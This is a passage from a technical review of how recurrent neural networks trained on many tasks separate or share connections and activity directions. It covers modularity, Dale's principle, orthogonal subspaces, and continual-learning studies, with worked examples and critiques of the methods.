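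Béna and Goodman note that in two earlier studies that penalised connection costs, modular organisation appeared only after the researchers added another regularisation or optimisation technique. In Liu and colleagues' method, the swaps are that additional technique. Sparse connectivity also does not guarantee modularity. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) describes recurrent networks trained with constraints derived from the cortex. Some variants performed well and had highly structured, sparse weights but did not become comparably modular. The few connections in a sparse network can form a chain or centre on a hub instead of forming modules.

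### Units that only excite or only inhibit

Most biological neurons either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them, a regularity known as Dale's principle. Units in an ordinary artificial network can do both. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, imposed the biological rule by writing the recurrent weights as

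$$W = \text{ReLU}(W_0)\, D$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the first factor has no negative entries. $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a +1 or −1 for each unit, which sets the sign of all that unit's outgoing connections. The network learns these signs during training, whereas earlier networks of this kind fixed them beforehand.

The researchers first trained networks on a single decision task, in which the network has to choose the stronger of two noisy inputs. They then grouped the units by which choice each favoured. In the constrained network, connections within each group were mostly excitatory and connections between the groups were mostly inhibitory, so each group strengthened its own activity and suppressed the other's. The ordinary network did not show this pattern.

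The sign rule offers a simple explanation for the difference. An ordinary unit can excite its own group and inhibit the other. Under Dale's principle, an excitatory unit can avoid exciting the other group only if its weights to that group are near zero, and a separate inhibitory unit must suppress that group. The constraint therefore replaces a difference in the sign of connections, which is easy to miss in a wiring diagram, with a difference in which connections exist.

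On the 20-task set, the constrained networks matched the accuracy of ordinary ones and had the highest modularity of all the networks compared, under two methods of grouping the units. The modularity score was signed, so it distinguished excitation from inhibition. The constrained networks were also much sparser, but some of that sparsity results from the formula itself. The entries of $W_0$ start as random numbers centred on zero, so ReLU sets about half of the connections to exactly zero before training. The derivative of ReLU is zero for negative numbers, so the task error does not directly change those connections afterwards. Wang and colleagues count a weight as small if it is below a tenth of σ. If σ is the standard deviation of the weights, only about 8 per cent of the weights in an untrained ordinary network would qualify. A fairer comparison would delete a random half of the ordinary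 network's connections at the start.

None of this tells us whether different tasks use different connections, but another experiment in the study comes closer. Wang and colleagues trained networks on Go, Anti, Delay Go and Delay Anti in turn, repeating the sequence for 10 rounds. In this version, Go tasks require choosing the stronger of two channels, and Anti tasks require choosing the weaker. The constrained networks forgot less between tasks than ordinary ones. To find out why, the researchers compared the gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$ that two tasks produce:

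$$\cos(g_A, g_B) = \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_A\|\,\|g_B\|}$$

A cosine near 1 means a step that helps one task also helps the other, and a negative cosine means it harms the other. In the one-weight example, the cosine at $w = 0$ is −1. With a separate weight for each task, it is 0 because each task's gradient is nonzero only for its own weight. In the constrained networks, the cosine was high for Go and Delay Go and close to zero for Go and Anti. In ordinary networks, it was about the same for both pairs.

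The accumulated weight changes suggest that opposing tasks share many connections, despite the apparent separation above. Over a whole block of training, the changes made during Go and those made during Anti were negatively correlated in the constrained networks. If the two tasks had changed separate sets of connections, the changes would have been roughly uncorrelated. A negative correlation means that many of the same weights moved one way during Go and back again during Anti, like a single shared weight moving between 1 and −1. Wang and colleagues also took the change that turned a Delay Go network into a Delay Anti network and added it to a network trained on Go. As they added more of it, performance shifted from Go to Anti. This shift did not occur in ordinary networks.

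Wang and colleagues caution that accumulated changes also reflect the optimiser and the training history. Still, the most natural reading is that the constraint organised how Go and Anti share weights without removing the sharing. Two tasks can share weights even when their gradients have a cosine of zero. For example, if the gradients are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, both tasks change both weights.

The networks performed worse in every test when each connection could have its own sign, instead of sharing one sign with the unit's other connections. So the unit-level rule helps in some way beyond keeping signs and sizes separate. This comparison covers performance, and it would be useful to know whether modularity also fell.

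### Modules built in advance

All these experiments wait for modules to form. Béna and Goodman instead built two recurrent modules, each with its own digit to identify, and asked when they would specialise. The number of links helps to explain why they found only weak specialisation even at a high $Q$. With 25 units in each module there are 625 possible connections in each direction. Their formula for $Q$ gives:

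| Links in each direction | Share of possible links | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.498 |
| 10 | 1.6% | 0.484 |
| 100 | 16% | 0.362 |

Going from one link between modules to ten barely changes $Q$, although it allows ten times as much communication. A network with ten links is almost perfectly modular by the usual standards, yet its modules can exchange far more than the one bit a module needs to send to solve the task. The number of links describes the relationship better than $Q$ does.

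Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a separate classifier to read each digit from each module's activity, silenced one module at a time, and checked how similar a module's activity remained when one digit stayed the same and the other varied. The three measures gave similar trends, and Béna and Goodman used the classifier for most of their further results. The classifier can detect whether a module contains information about a digit, but this doesn't show that the network relies on that module for the digit.

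Specialisation depended on how distinct the parts of the problem were. When the two digits were often the same, the modules did not specialise, because one digit already revealed much about the other. When the modules identified letters drawn from two different sets, they specialised more than they did with digits from one common set.

A network does not always separate a task's distinct parts on its own. In Tomoda and colleagues' two-bit memory task, units came to respond to mixtures of both bits when the researchers left out the penalty on shared information.

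A shortage of resources also encouraged specialisation in Béna and Goodman's networks, but which resource mattered most depended on which digits each module received. When each module received only its own digit, it was the number of links between the modules, since information about the other digit could arrive only through them. When both modules received both digits, it was the number of units in each module. Large modules each learned to recognise both digits. Weaker specialisation appeared once the modules became too small for one of them to recognise both.

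The design of the outputs also affected specialisation. In some networks each module had its own output, and the more confident module's output was used as the answer. Often one module came to determine the answers, so it needed information about both digits and looked less specialised. Béna and Goodman note that this is arguably still a division of labour, with one module determining the answer and the other supplying context, though their measures do not detect it. A shared output produced more specialisation, as did a narrow layer of five units between the modules and the output.

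Specialisation also changed within a single trial, as the network processed its input over a few time steps. With constant images and many links, specialisation dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate and then stayed level. When the images contained fresh noise at every step, it kept falling, presumably because each step brought new information worth exchanging. In another version, the digits appeared at random times. If only one digit was visible, both modules began to specialise in it. When the second digit appeared, each module first specialised in its own digit and then gradually lost that specialisation, faster when there were more links.

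A network may use separate connections for different tasks early in a trial and the same connections later. A mask or an ablation score averaged over the whole trial would show partial sharing and hide this change. Removing a connection only during the stimulus, or only during the delay, would reveal it.

### Which causes matter most?

The location of inputs and outputs is the best-supported explanation for why tasks come to use separate recurrent connections. Béna and Goodman varied it directly and found that modules with separate inputs specialised more. This agrees with Csordás and colleagues' LSTM results.

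Conflict between tasks is the clearest cause in theory, but it has less experimental support. The LSTM used many of the same connections for addition and multiplication, although they require very different computations. Go and Anti require opposite responses, yet training seems to have moved shared weights back and forth between the two tasks in Wang and colleagues' networks. However, those networks learned the tasks in turn, and in the one-weight example the weight should stay at zero only when trials of both tasks are mixed. Conflict should therefore separate tasks most strongly in mixed training, which is also where the specialised groups of units appeared in the 2019 study.

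Reducing a network's capacity probably separates its tasks at first, then makes them overlap again. In a large network, several parts can each learn every task, so the tasks overlap. With less capacity, the parts can't all learn everything and begin to divide the work, as Béna and Goodman's modules did when both saw both digits. With even less, the network has too few weights to keep conflicting tasks apart, and performance suffers. Wu and Gu's 25- and 16-unit networks seem to fall in this last range. If this account is right, tasks should overlap least in networks that are only just large enough to learn them all, and whether a smaller network is more modular than a larger one would depend on the sizes compared.

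A penalty on weights seems to work mainly by strengthening a division that the tasks already tend to produce. By penalizing duplication, it pushes conflicting tasks onto separate connections and compatible tasks onto shared ones. A penalty on distance also gives the division a spatial layout. The evidence for incremental training is promising, but it rests on modularity of the wiring, and growth, task order and uneven weights could each explain part of the result.

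Experiments could separate these causes by making conflict adjustable. For example, task A could ask for a response at the angle of the stimulus, and task B for a response rotated by $\theta$ degrees. At $\theta = 0$ the tasks are identical, and at $\theta = 180$ they are Go and Anti. If a network gave the same response in both tasks, its best choice would be the average of the two correct response vectors, which leaves each task a squared error of

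$$\sin^2(\theta/2)$$

This is 0.07 at 30 degrees, 0.5 at 90 and 1 at 180. Researchers could train networks of several sizes on mixed trials at each angle, with and without a sparsity penalty, and keep only those that learned both tasks equally well. They could then find a mask for each task and compare the masks' overlap with the overlap expected by chance. If conflict drives separation, the overlap should fall steadily as the angle grows. If capacity matters more, network size should affect the overlap more than the angle does.

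## Can tasks stay apart while sharing the same connections?

Two tasks can depend on exactly the same connections without disturbing each other. A connection's effect depends on the activity passing through it, and two tasks can use different patterns of activity across the same units. If each unit is an axis of a space, a pattern of activity is a direction in that space. Two directions are orthogonal (perpendicular) if multiplying their values unit by unit and adding the results gives zero.

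### Two units and four connections

Consider two units with no activation function, so that $h_{t+1} = W h_t$, where

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

Task A has to hold a number $x$, and it enters the network by setting both units to $x$. Task B has to let a number $y$ fade by half at every step, and it enters by setting unit 1 to $y$ and unit 2 to $-y$. One step gives

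$$W\begin{pmatrix} x \\ x \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} x \\ x \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W\begin{pmatrix} y \\ -y \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5y \\ -0.5y \end{pmatrix}$$

The output for task A is the average of the two units, and the output for task B is half their difference. The network can do both tasks at once. If the units start at $x+y$ and $x-y$, the outputs after one step are still $x$ and $0.5y$.

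Yet every connection serves both tasks. Without the connection from unit 2 to unit 1, task A returns $0.875x$ instead of $x$, and task B returns $0.625y$ instead of $0.5y$. Cutting any one of the four connections causes errors of the same size in both tasks, so an ablation study would give an overlap ratio of 1.

Training can also change one task without affecting the other. Adding 0.25 to both self-connections and subtracting 0.25 from the two connections between the units makes the network hold task B's number instead of letting it fade. This changes all four weights, but the units are equally active in task A, so the changes cancel there.

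A second network can perform the same computation with unit 1 carrying the average and unit 2 carrying half the difference. It needs only two self-connections, with weights of 1 and 0.5, so each task has its own connection and the overlap ratio is 0. In a linear network, then, the overlap ratio depends on how the patterns line up with the units as well as on the computation.

An activation function removes this freedom because it acts on each unit separately. It also lets perpendicular tasks interfere. Suppose the two units pass their input through tanh, and task B adds +0.1 to one input and −0.1 to the other. If task A adds nothing, half the difference between the outputs is about 0.1. If task A adds 2 to both inputs, which is perpendicular to task B's contribution, the units operate where tanh is nearly flat, and half the difference falls to about 0.007.

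### Many tasks in one weight matrix

Marschall, Clark and Litwin-Kumar (2026), in *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection*, worked out what this kind of interference does in a large network. They constructed the weights instead of training them:

$$J_{ij} = \sum_{\mu=1}^{P} D^{(\mu)} \sum_{r=1}^{R} m_i^{(\mu,r)}\, n_j^{(\mu,r)}$$

$J_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$, $P$ is the number of tasks, and $D^{(\mu)}$ is the strength of task $\mu$. Each task has $R$ pairs of vectors, $m$ and $n$. In each pair, $n$ reads a pattern from the units' activity, and $m$ writes a pattern back as input. The vectors of different tasks are random and independent, so in a large network they are nearly perpendicular. Within a task, the overlaps between the $m$ and $n$ vectors determine how the task's activity behaves, for example whether it oscillates or settles into one of two stable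 states.

Every task contributes to every weight. With 1,000 equally strong tasks, one task's typical contribution is about 3 per cent of the size of a typical weight ($1/\sqrt{1000}$), so a connection can't meaningfully be assigned to any one task.

Let $g$ be the average slope of the activation function across the units, and let $s^{(\mu)}$ be the largest real part among the eigenvalues of task $\mu$'s overlap matrix, which measures how strongly the task's activity feeds itself. With only a few tasks, weak activity in the task's directions grows if

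$$D^{(\mu)} s^{(\mu)} g > 1$$

and dies away if the product is below 1. As the activity grows, it pushes units towards their flat extremes and lowers $g$ for every task. The strongest task stops growing when its own product reaches 1, by which time the product for every other task is below 1.

In one of Marschall and colleagues' simulations, a task with two stable states had a strength of 2.2, an oscillating task had a strength of 2, and $s$ was 0.8 for both. The stronger task brings $g$ down to $1/(2.2 \times 0.8) \approx 0.57$. The product for the oscillation is then $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.57 \approx 0.91$, which is below 1, so the oscillation dies out, though it would have continued on its own. When the oscillation was the stronger task, the other task lost both of its stable states.

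A larger network makes the directions more nearly perpendicular, but it doesn't solve this problem because the tasks still share units and therefore share $g$. Marschall and colleagues note that several populations of units, each with its own average slope, could in principle keep several tasks active at once. Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues (2022) reached a related conclusion from trained networks, where adding dimensions of activity was enough for various tasks, but flexible mappings from inputs to outputs required distinct subpopulations of units. Separating tasks by direction may therefore not entirely replace separating them by unit.

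As the number of tasks rises, the dominant task's activity first weakens gradually and then collapses. The network enters what Marschall and colleagues call the spontaneous state, in which activity fluctuates irregularly and each task's dynamics remain only in a weak and noisy form. To select a task, they raise its strength, $D^{(\mu)}$, until its activity grows again and suppresses the rest. Just above this threshold, single units still fluctuate irregularly, but the fluctuations average out in the task's own directions. Raising $D^{(\mu)}$ further removes the fluctuations from single units too. In the 1,000-task example, doubling one task's strength would change a typical weight by only about 3 per cent.

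This explains how a small change in connections could switch tasks, but ordinary multitask networks switch with an input cue instead. Marschall and colleagues found that adding input along a task's $m$ direction did not select the task. In a public review of the paper, a reviewer objects that trained networks do switch tasks through input, and that the useful input may lie along another direction, such as $n$. The reviewer also questions whether shared slope alone explains the collapse. With $R=2$, each task has four vectors, so the vectors cannot all be linearly independent once a network of $N$ units has more than $N/4$ tasks. The simulations use well over $N/4$ tasks, so overlap between tasks may also contribute to the collapse.

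The model also has no stimuli or responses, and its tasks share no steps. The suppression takes time to develop, so it might matter less in a short laboratory trial than in activity that runs indefinitely.

### Keeping new learning out of old directions

Marschall and colleagues built perpendicular tasks into the weights by hand. *Organizing recurrent network dynamics by task-computation to enable continual learning* (Duncker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2020) presents a learning rule that encourages a network to make tasks perpendicular as it learns them one after another.

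At each time step, the recurrent units receive a combined list of numbers $z_t$, which contains the current unit activities and the external inputs. The matrix $W$ holds all the weights that act on this list. The rule works as follows:

1. Train the network on the first task.
2. Run the trained network on that task and collect every $z_t$ as a column of a matrix $Z$. Only the product $ZZ^{\mathsf T}$ has to be stored, so the old trials can be thrown away.
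3. Compute two matrices that shrink the directions the task has used:

$$P_z = \left(I + \tfrac{1}{\alpha} ZZ^{\mathsf T}\right)^{-1}, \qquad P_{wz} = \left(I + \tfrac{1}{\alpha} WZZ^{\mathsf T}W^{\mathsf T}\right)^{-1}$$

4. On the next task, compute the ordinary gradient $\nabla_W L$ and change the weights in proportion to $P_{wz}\,(\nabla_W L)\,P_z$, with the sign that reduces the error. Treat the output weights in the same way.
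5. Add the new task's activity to $ZZ^{\mathsf T}$ and return to step 3.

If the old tasks' activity along some direction has a total squared size of $a$, then $P_z$ multiplies changes along that direction by $1/(1+a/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is a small constant. It leaves changes along an unused direction ($a=0$) intact and reduces changes along a direction with $a=99\alpha$ to 1 per cent of their original size. A smaller $\alpha$ protects the directions used by old tasks more strongly.

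$P_z$ makes the effects of the weight changes almost cancel when the network receives an old activity pattern, as they did for task A in the two-unit network. $P_{wz}$ prevents the weight changes from adding activity in directions where old tasks already produce it. Neither matrix reserves connections for particular tasks, and a single update can change every weight.

Duncker and colleagues tested the rule in networks with rectified units on four tasks, two Pro tasks, which work like Go, and two Anti tasks. In one task of each pair the stimulus stays visible until the response, and in the other it disappears and the network has to remember it. With ordinary gradient descent, the network forgot earlier tasks as soon as it began training on a task with the opposite response rule. Two established methods that penalise changes to individually important weights also failed to keep performance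 high on all four tasks. The new rule succeeded, and the fixed points from earlier tasks rotated by less than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) during later learning.

Tasks with the same response rule used similar directions, while Pro and Anti tasks used nearly perpendicular ones. The learning rule allows this sharing because a new task can use an old direction if the existing dynamics suit that task. The networks also learned a second task faster when the first had the same response rule.

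Duncker and colleagues tested whether these directions mattered for performance. They found the directions that captured 95 per cent of the variance in activity during one task, then removed them from the network's state at every time step while it performed another. Performance fell more when the two tasks had the same response rule.

When the network learned all four tasks together, with no special rule to protect old tasks, Pro and Anti tasks overlapped more. They shared directions during the memory period, and trials that required the same response reached similar states whether the rule was Pro or Anti. Networks trained this way also performed slightly better. The perpendicular directions were therefore largely a result of protecting old tasks. Opposite responses don't always force tasks apart; if they did, mixed training should have kept these tasks well separated, since every update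 has to work for both. Later methods for learning tasks in sequence, such as the one in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025), are also designed to combine protection with reuse.

### Directions in networks trained without such a rule

Separate directions can also appear without any protection for old tasks. The tanh networks that Saha and colleagues trained on 11 tasks at once are the best example, because silencing units in these networks did not separate Anti from a simple decision task. They next looked for a rotation $Q$ of the activity such that one block of the rotated coordinates $Qh$ was enough to perform Anti, another was enough for the decision task, and a third held everything else. They then set one block to zero at every time step, rotated the activity back and let the network continue.

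Their index compares the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy, $s_A$ and $s_B$, with the larger of the two unintended drops, $c_A$ and $c_B$:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(\min(s_A, s_B) - \max(c_A, c_B),\; 0\big)$$

If the two ablations reduced accuracy on their own tasks by 0.6 and 0.7 and on the other task by 0.2 and 0.1, the index would be $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$. A rotation raised the tanh networks' score from zero to 0.37, and the score rose to 0.47 when the directions didn't have to be perpendicular. Softplus networks scored 0.59 with single units and 0.73 after a rotation.

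So the tanh networks kept the two tasks partly apart, in a way that unit clusters could not reveal. The separation was far from complete, however, and a flexible search has more chances to find a favourable split. The search is also imperfect. Softplus networks scored slightly lower with unrestricted directions (0.70) than with perpendicular ones, even though the unrestricted search could also have chosen perpendicular directions.

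*KPFlow* (2025) describes when this kind of organisation appeared in 20 gated networks that learned four tasks together. Activity came to align by whether a task was Pro or Anti, at a similar point in training across the networks. Aligned activity is one form of sharing, but, as *KPFlow* notes, it does not establish that tasks reuse the same fixed points. Earlier work on dynamical motifs examined that reuse directly.

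Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, found mostly overlapping directions. They trained 20 networks of 256 units by reinforcement learning, with separate excitatory and inhibitory units. Each network learned five tasks in which it had to choose the most valuable offer:

- In the standard task, two goods varied in quantity.
- The risky task added a probability of receiving each good.
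- In the bundles task, each offer combined two goods.
- The ternary task had three offers.
- In the sequential task, two offers appeared one after the other, with a delay between them.

Battista and colleagues found the main directions of activity for each task and measured the principal angles between them. An angle of 0 degrees means that two tasks share a direction. The standard, risky, bundles and ternary tasks overlapped heavily, while the sequential task was nearly perpendicular to all of them. Battista and colleagues attribute this separation to the sequential task's need for working memory.

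These measurements come from the last 200 milliseconds of the cue period, before the network had received any offer. The cue's input weights were also very similar for the first four tasks and different for the sequential one. The angles may therefore mostly reflect the state the cue puts the network in while it waits, rather than whether the later comparison of values happens in separate directions.

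Perpendicular activity patterns also don't show that tasks share units or connections. If two tasks activate no units in common, their patterns are automatically perpendicular because every term in their dot product is zero. Battista and colleagues found separate groups of units. In one representative network, silencing the group that varied mainly in the sequential task damaged that task and left the others largely intact, while silencing a shared group damaged all five. The sequential task's separate direction could therefore come partly from its separate units.

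A network can also keep tasks apart without using perpendicular directions for their activity. *Learning Options for Compositional Motor Control with Adapter Banks* (2026) reports this for five compound movements in a single LSTM, where small learned adapters select which movement the network makes. The tasks' activity lay in nearly the same subspace, but how it changed over time differed more between some movements than others. Movements that turned the same way had similar dynamics.

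### Changing the units or changing the connections

How a network receives its task cue affects which of these arrangements it can use. Vedovati and Ching (2024), in *Synergistic pathways of modulation enable robust task packing within neural dynamics*, compared a cue that changes the excitability of units with one that changes the strength of connections. For task $k$, their network follows

$$\tau \dot{x} = -x + J^{(k)} \tanh(x) + B u_s + \beta d_k, \qquad J^{(k)}_{ij} = J_{ij}\,(1 + \alpha\, h_{ik} h_{jk})$$

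Here $x$ is the state of the units, $u_s$ is the stimulus, and $B$ holds the stimulus weights. Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves only the excitability term $\beta d_k$, which adds a constant to each unit exactly as an ordinary cue does. Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves only the changes to connections. Both versions have the same number of task-specific parameters, one per unit for each task.

The networks had to remember a point on a circle and respond in a way that depended on the task. Vedovati and Ching varied the number of units and tasks, and compared the error after 1,000 rounds of training. For the same number of tasks, changing excitability could require up to six times as many units as changing connections.

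The difference may arise because the product $h_{ik}h_{jk}$ can strengthen one of a unit's outgoing connections while weakening another. A constant input affects how strongly a unit responds to small changes in its other inputs, so near a given state it scales all of that unit's outgoing connections by the same factor. However, training in the study's other experiments usually took about 5,000 rounds to level off, so some of the sixfold difference could reflect slower learning with excitability cues rather than a lower limit on how many tasks fit.

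The two cues also arranged memories differently. Each task formed a ring of states during the delay, which shifted sideways when the cue changed excitability and rotated when it changed connections. Without other input, changing connections cannot shift a ring away from the origin, because the origin remains an equilibrium and every equilibrium has a mirror image on the other side. Rings that shift without rotating lie in parallel planes, so their positions keep the tasks apart, but they share all their directions once each task's average activity is subtracted. A network with both kinds of cue could shift and rotate its rings, and its responses varied much less when the cue was noisy.

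The connection-changing cue also makes it harder to say what "the same connections" means. The tasks share one stored weight $J_{ij}$, but its effective value differs between them. If $\alpha h_{ik}h_{jk} = -1$, the effective weight is zero during task $k$, so the network separates the tasks by connection.

### What a high overlap ratio can mean

Two tasks may have a high overlap ratio because they share a step, such as holding an angle, or because they pass different patterns through the same weights. They may also require conflicting values for the same weights, so that neither task gets the values it needs. The ratio cannot distinguish these cases, so it is not evidence that the tasks perform the same computation or that training on one will damage the other. But a high ratio does mean that deleting connections is a poor way to remove one task, and that freezing every connection one task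 uses would leave few free for the other.

To distinguish separation by connection from separation by direction, researchers need to disrupt both connections and directions in the same network. They could remove the connections task B uses and test task A. After restoring those connections, they could remove the directions that carry most of B's activity, as Duncker and colleagues did, and test A again. Both interventions should make B fail, and researchers should compare the damage to A with the effect of removing the same number of random connections or directions.

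| Task A after removing B's connections | Task A after removing B's directions | Most likely arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Survives | Survives | Separate connections, with separate directions as a possible by-product |
| Fails | Survives | Shared connections, separate directions |
| Survives | Fails | Separate connections that carry overlapping patterns |
| Fails | Fails | Shared connections and directions |

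The result in the last row would not establish whether the tasks share a step or differ in position or dynamics. Comparing their fixed points could help settle this. Saha and colleagues' tanh networks would be a good place to start, because removing directions in them separates Anti from the decision task to some extent, while removing units does not. Training a mask for each task would show whether the connections separate too.

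## Does separation speed up later learning and protect earlier tasks?

Keeping tasks apart, whether by connection or by direction, could affect later learning in three ways. Training on a new task may disturb less of what the old tasks need. The new task may also reuse a part that the network learned for an old task, such as a memory for angles. Finally, the layout of the connections may suit tasks of this kind, so that a network with the same wiring would learn them quickly even from new random weights.

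In some of the experiments on these effects, the modules emerged in training, and in others a designer built them in.

### Protection and speed are different benefits

Suppose a network has already learned task A, which needs a weight of 1, and now has to learn task B, which needs a weight of $b$. It can retrain A's weight, or it can train a new one that starts at 0 and that the cue switches on only in task B. Each training step on task B closes a tenth of the remaining distance to $b$, and the task counts as learned once the weight is within 0.01 of $b$.

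| Weight that task B needs | Steps when retraining A's weight | Steps with a fresh weight | Squared error on task A after retraining its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 43 | about 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 38 | about 0.25 |
| −1 | 51 | 44 | about 4 |

In every row, the fresh weight leaves task A with no error. But it speeds up learning task B only when $b$ is below 0.5, and it nearly doubles the learning time when the tasks are almost the same. A network can therefore retain old tasks well but learn new ones slowly, so measuring only one of these benefits gives little evidence about the other.

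### Protecting the first task

In 2015, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune reported that modularity helped simulated organisms evolve to learn new skills without forgetting old ones. Korte, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?*, tested whether built-in modules prevent forgetting in recurrent networks. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* has the same lead author, design, measures and pattern of results, and adds details of the controls. The two papers appear to report the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent support.

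In task A, the network learns where six plants belong on a circular dial in summer and in winter. The task's rule is that each plant's winter position is its summer position rotated by a fixed angle. Task B has six new plants and a rule that is the same, slightly different or very different. The network trains on A, then on B, then on A again. In this last stage, winter trials provide no training signal, so the angle between the network's summer and winter answers shows which rule it now follows.

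To score interference, the researchers fitted these angles $\phi$ with a mixture of two bell-shaped curves on the circle, one centred on each task's rule:

$$p(\phi) = \pi_A \, \text{VM}(\phi \mid \theta_A, \kappa) + (1-\pi_A)\, \text{VM}(\phi \mid \theta_B, \kappa)$$

$\text{VM}$ is the von Mises distribution, the circular counterpart of the normal distribution. $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two rules, and $\kappa$ sets how narrow the curves are. Interference is $1-\pi_A$, so it is 0 if all the answers follow A's rule and 1 if they all follow B's.

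The single network had 50 tanh units, and the modular one had two modules of 25. The researchers multiplied the starting weights by a factor $\gamma$ between 0.001 and 2. With large starting weights, the random network already responds differently to each stimulus before training, which can leave those responses mostly unchanged. With small ones, training has to create the responses, and the activity ends up in fewer dimensions, measured as the number of directions needed to capture 99 per cent of the variance. The researchers trained about 3,050 networks, covering five values of $\gamma$, two architectures and 305 training schedules.

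The modular network retained task A at every value of $\gamma$. The single network did about as well when the starting weights were large. At the smallest values of $\gamma$, its accuracy on task A fell most after training on a very different rule, and interference also rose with the slightly different rule. Korte and colleagues conclude that dimensionality determines when modularity matters. But they acknowledge that $\gamma$ also affects how training proceeds, so a safer conclusion is that separation mattered when the starting weights were small.

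The modular network's equations almost guarantee its success, so the experiment is more informative about when a single network forgets than about how modules help. During task B, module A receives no input, and its units have no constant offsets. If each trial starts from zero activity, every unit in the module stays at $\tanh(0) = 0$. An output weight's gradient is the output error times the activity of the unit it comes from, so the gradients for module A's output weights are all zero. Its input and recurrent weights don't change either. The two tasks share only the four output offsets out of the network's 2,054 trainable parameters.

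The same reasoning casts doubt on Korte and colleagues' report that, in the modular network, activity for the two tasks overlapped when the rules matched and moved apart as the rules diverged. If each task activates only its own module, the two tasks' activity is perpendicular whatever their rules. The later paper's main text groups the stimuli by "feature", a word it also uses for the season, and reports the largest angle between the groups, but its appendix groups them by task and reports the smallest. The published angles may therefore not measure overlap between tasks.

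The single network had 1,250 more input and recurrent weights than the modular one, so a lack of weights doesn't explain why it forgot. The modular network's advantage shrank when both modules received all the input, so it came partly from how the input was routed and not only from splitting the recurrent connections. The advantage remained when the researchers added up to half of the possible connections between the modules.

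The experiment also measured transfer, as accuracy on the first six winter trials of task B minus accuracy on the last six of task A. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so a network that had mastered A but learned nothing useful for B would have a transfer of about −0.5. The modular network scored roughly this, because training on A never changed the module for B. In the single network, transfer depended on how similar the rules were and was worst for very different rules with small starting weights. Korte and colleagues note that complete separation may eliminate transfer along with interference. They did not report how many trials task B took to learn, so the experiment provides evidence about protection but not about learning speed.

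### Separate weights for each step of a task

*Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* describes a network that protects old tasks without isolating them. One system infers which step of a trial is under way, such as the stimulus, the memory delay or a particular kind of response. A recurrent network then uses weights that belong to that step:

$$W_t = \sum_z p_t(z)\, U_z V_z^{\mathsf T}$$

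Here $p_t(z)$ is the inferred probability that the trial is in step $z$ at time $t$. The matrices $U_z$ and $V_z$ are narrow, and their product is a low-rank component of the recurrent weights. Each step also has its own input and output weights.

The factor $p_t(z)$ multiplies the component in the equation, so it also multiplies the component's gradient. This protects unused steps, because training does not change the component for a step with zero probability. Two tasks that contain the same step train the same component. For example, a memory task with a response towards the stimulus and one with a response away from it share every step except the final response.

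This separates the trainable parameters, not the connections. The product $U_z V_z^{\mathsf T}$ can have a nonzero entry for every pair of units, so every step may use every connection, with a different effective weight.

The researchers trained the network on six tasks, one after another, and it kept them all. Five alternatives did worse:

- Ordinary training forgot earlier tasks soon after each switch.
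- A penalty on changing individually important weights failed to prevent this.
- Confining weight changes to unused directions worked better, but later tasks became progressively harder to learn.
- A network that generated separate weights for each task, with a penalty for changing the old ones, still forgot some early tasks.
- A network whose low-rank components were scaled by a second, jointly trained network forgot quickly.

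The last alternative is the most useful comparison because its recurrent weights have a similar form to the successful network's. Its controlling network kept learning from the errors on each new task, so new training could overwrite both the components and the choice of which to use. The successful network learned to recognise steps through a separate process, which retained the structure of old tasks.

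Sharing steps also helped learning. For nearly all pairs of tasks, the network learned the second faster after training on the first. The main exceptions were memory tasks learned after tasks with few steps in common. Their error fell quickly at first but sometimes settled slightly higher than it did without the earlier training. When training switched to a new task before the network had finished learning the old one, error on the old task kept falling as long as the two shared steps, which could not happen if the tasks used completely separate connections.

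Before the final test, the network had learned the no-delay versions of both memory tasks and the delayed version that required a response towards the stimulus. The new task required a response away from the stimulus after a delay. The researchers froze the recurrent network and trained only the system that infers steps. Accuracy reached about 83 per cent within 40 trials. Three of the alternatives, whose weights could all change, reached 53 to 64 per cent after 512 trials.

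The comparison is somewhat generous to the new design because every step the task needed already had its own weights, and only the order of the steps was new. The network found the steps itself, but a designer decided that each should have its own weights. Still, the comparison shows that separation can protect old tasks and support fast learning if each step, rather than each task, has its own weights.

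### Fast learning from shared parts

Reuse can also emerge without such a design. In *Schema formation in a neural population subspace underlies learning-to-learn*, Goudar, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary recurrent networks on up to 1,000 problems in sequence. Each problem had two new stimuli, described by ten random features, and the network had to learn which of two responses went with each. On every trial, the network responded one second after the stimulus disappeared. Once it was accurate enough, it moved on to the next problem. The training did not explicitly reward fast learning.

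The first problem took a few thousand trials and the second a few hundred. After several hundred problems, the number levelled off at about 20. Part of the first drop comes from learning to wait and to produce any response at all, so Goudar and colleagues described the improvement from the second problem onwards, with an exponential curve:

$$N(p) = N_\infty + c\, e^{-p/\tau}$$

$N(p)$ is the number of trials needed after $p$ earlier problems, and $c$ is the initial excess over the final level, $N_\infty$. Across 30 networks, $N_\infty$ averaged 21 trials and $\tau$ averaged 48 problems. With these averages, the excess halves about every 33 problems.

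To find out what carried over, the researchers split the activity into a decision-related part shared by all the problems and a part that depended on the stimuli. The shared part had only two or three dimensions but accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in activity across the first 50 problems. It kept the network from responding during the delay and then drove one response or the other. The network learned new problems by linking new stimuli to these existing patterns.

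They then tested whether reuse was responsible for the faster learning. After the first problem, they changed the output weights so that they no longer read the common part, and froze them. The network then had to build new decision patterns for the second problem, and it learned as slowly as an untrained network learning its first. Freezing the output weights without changing them did not cause this slowdown, and neither did changing how they read the stimulus-related part.

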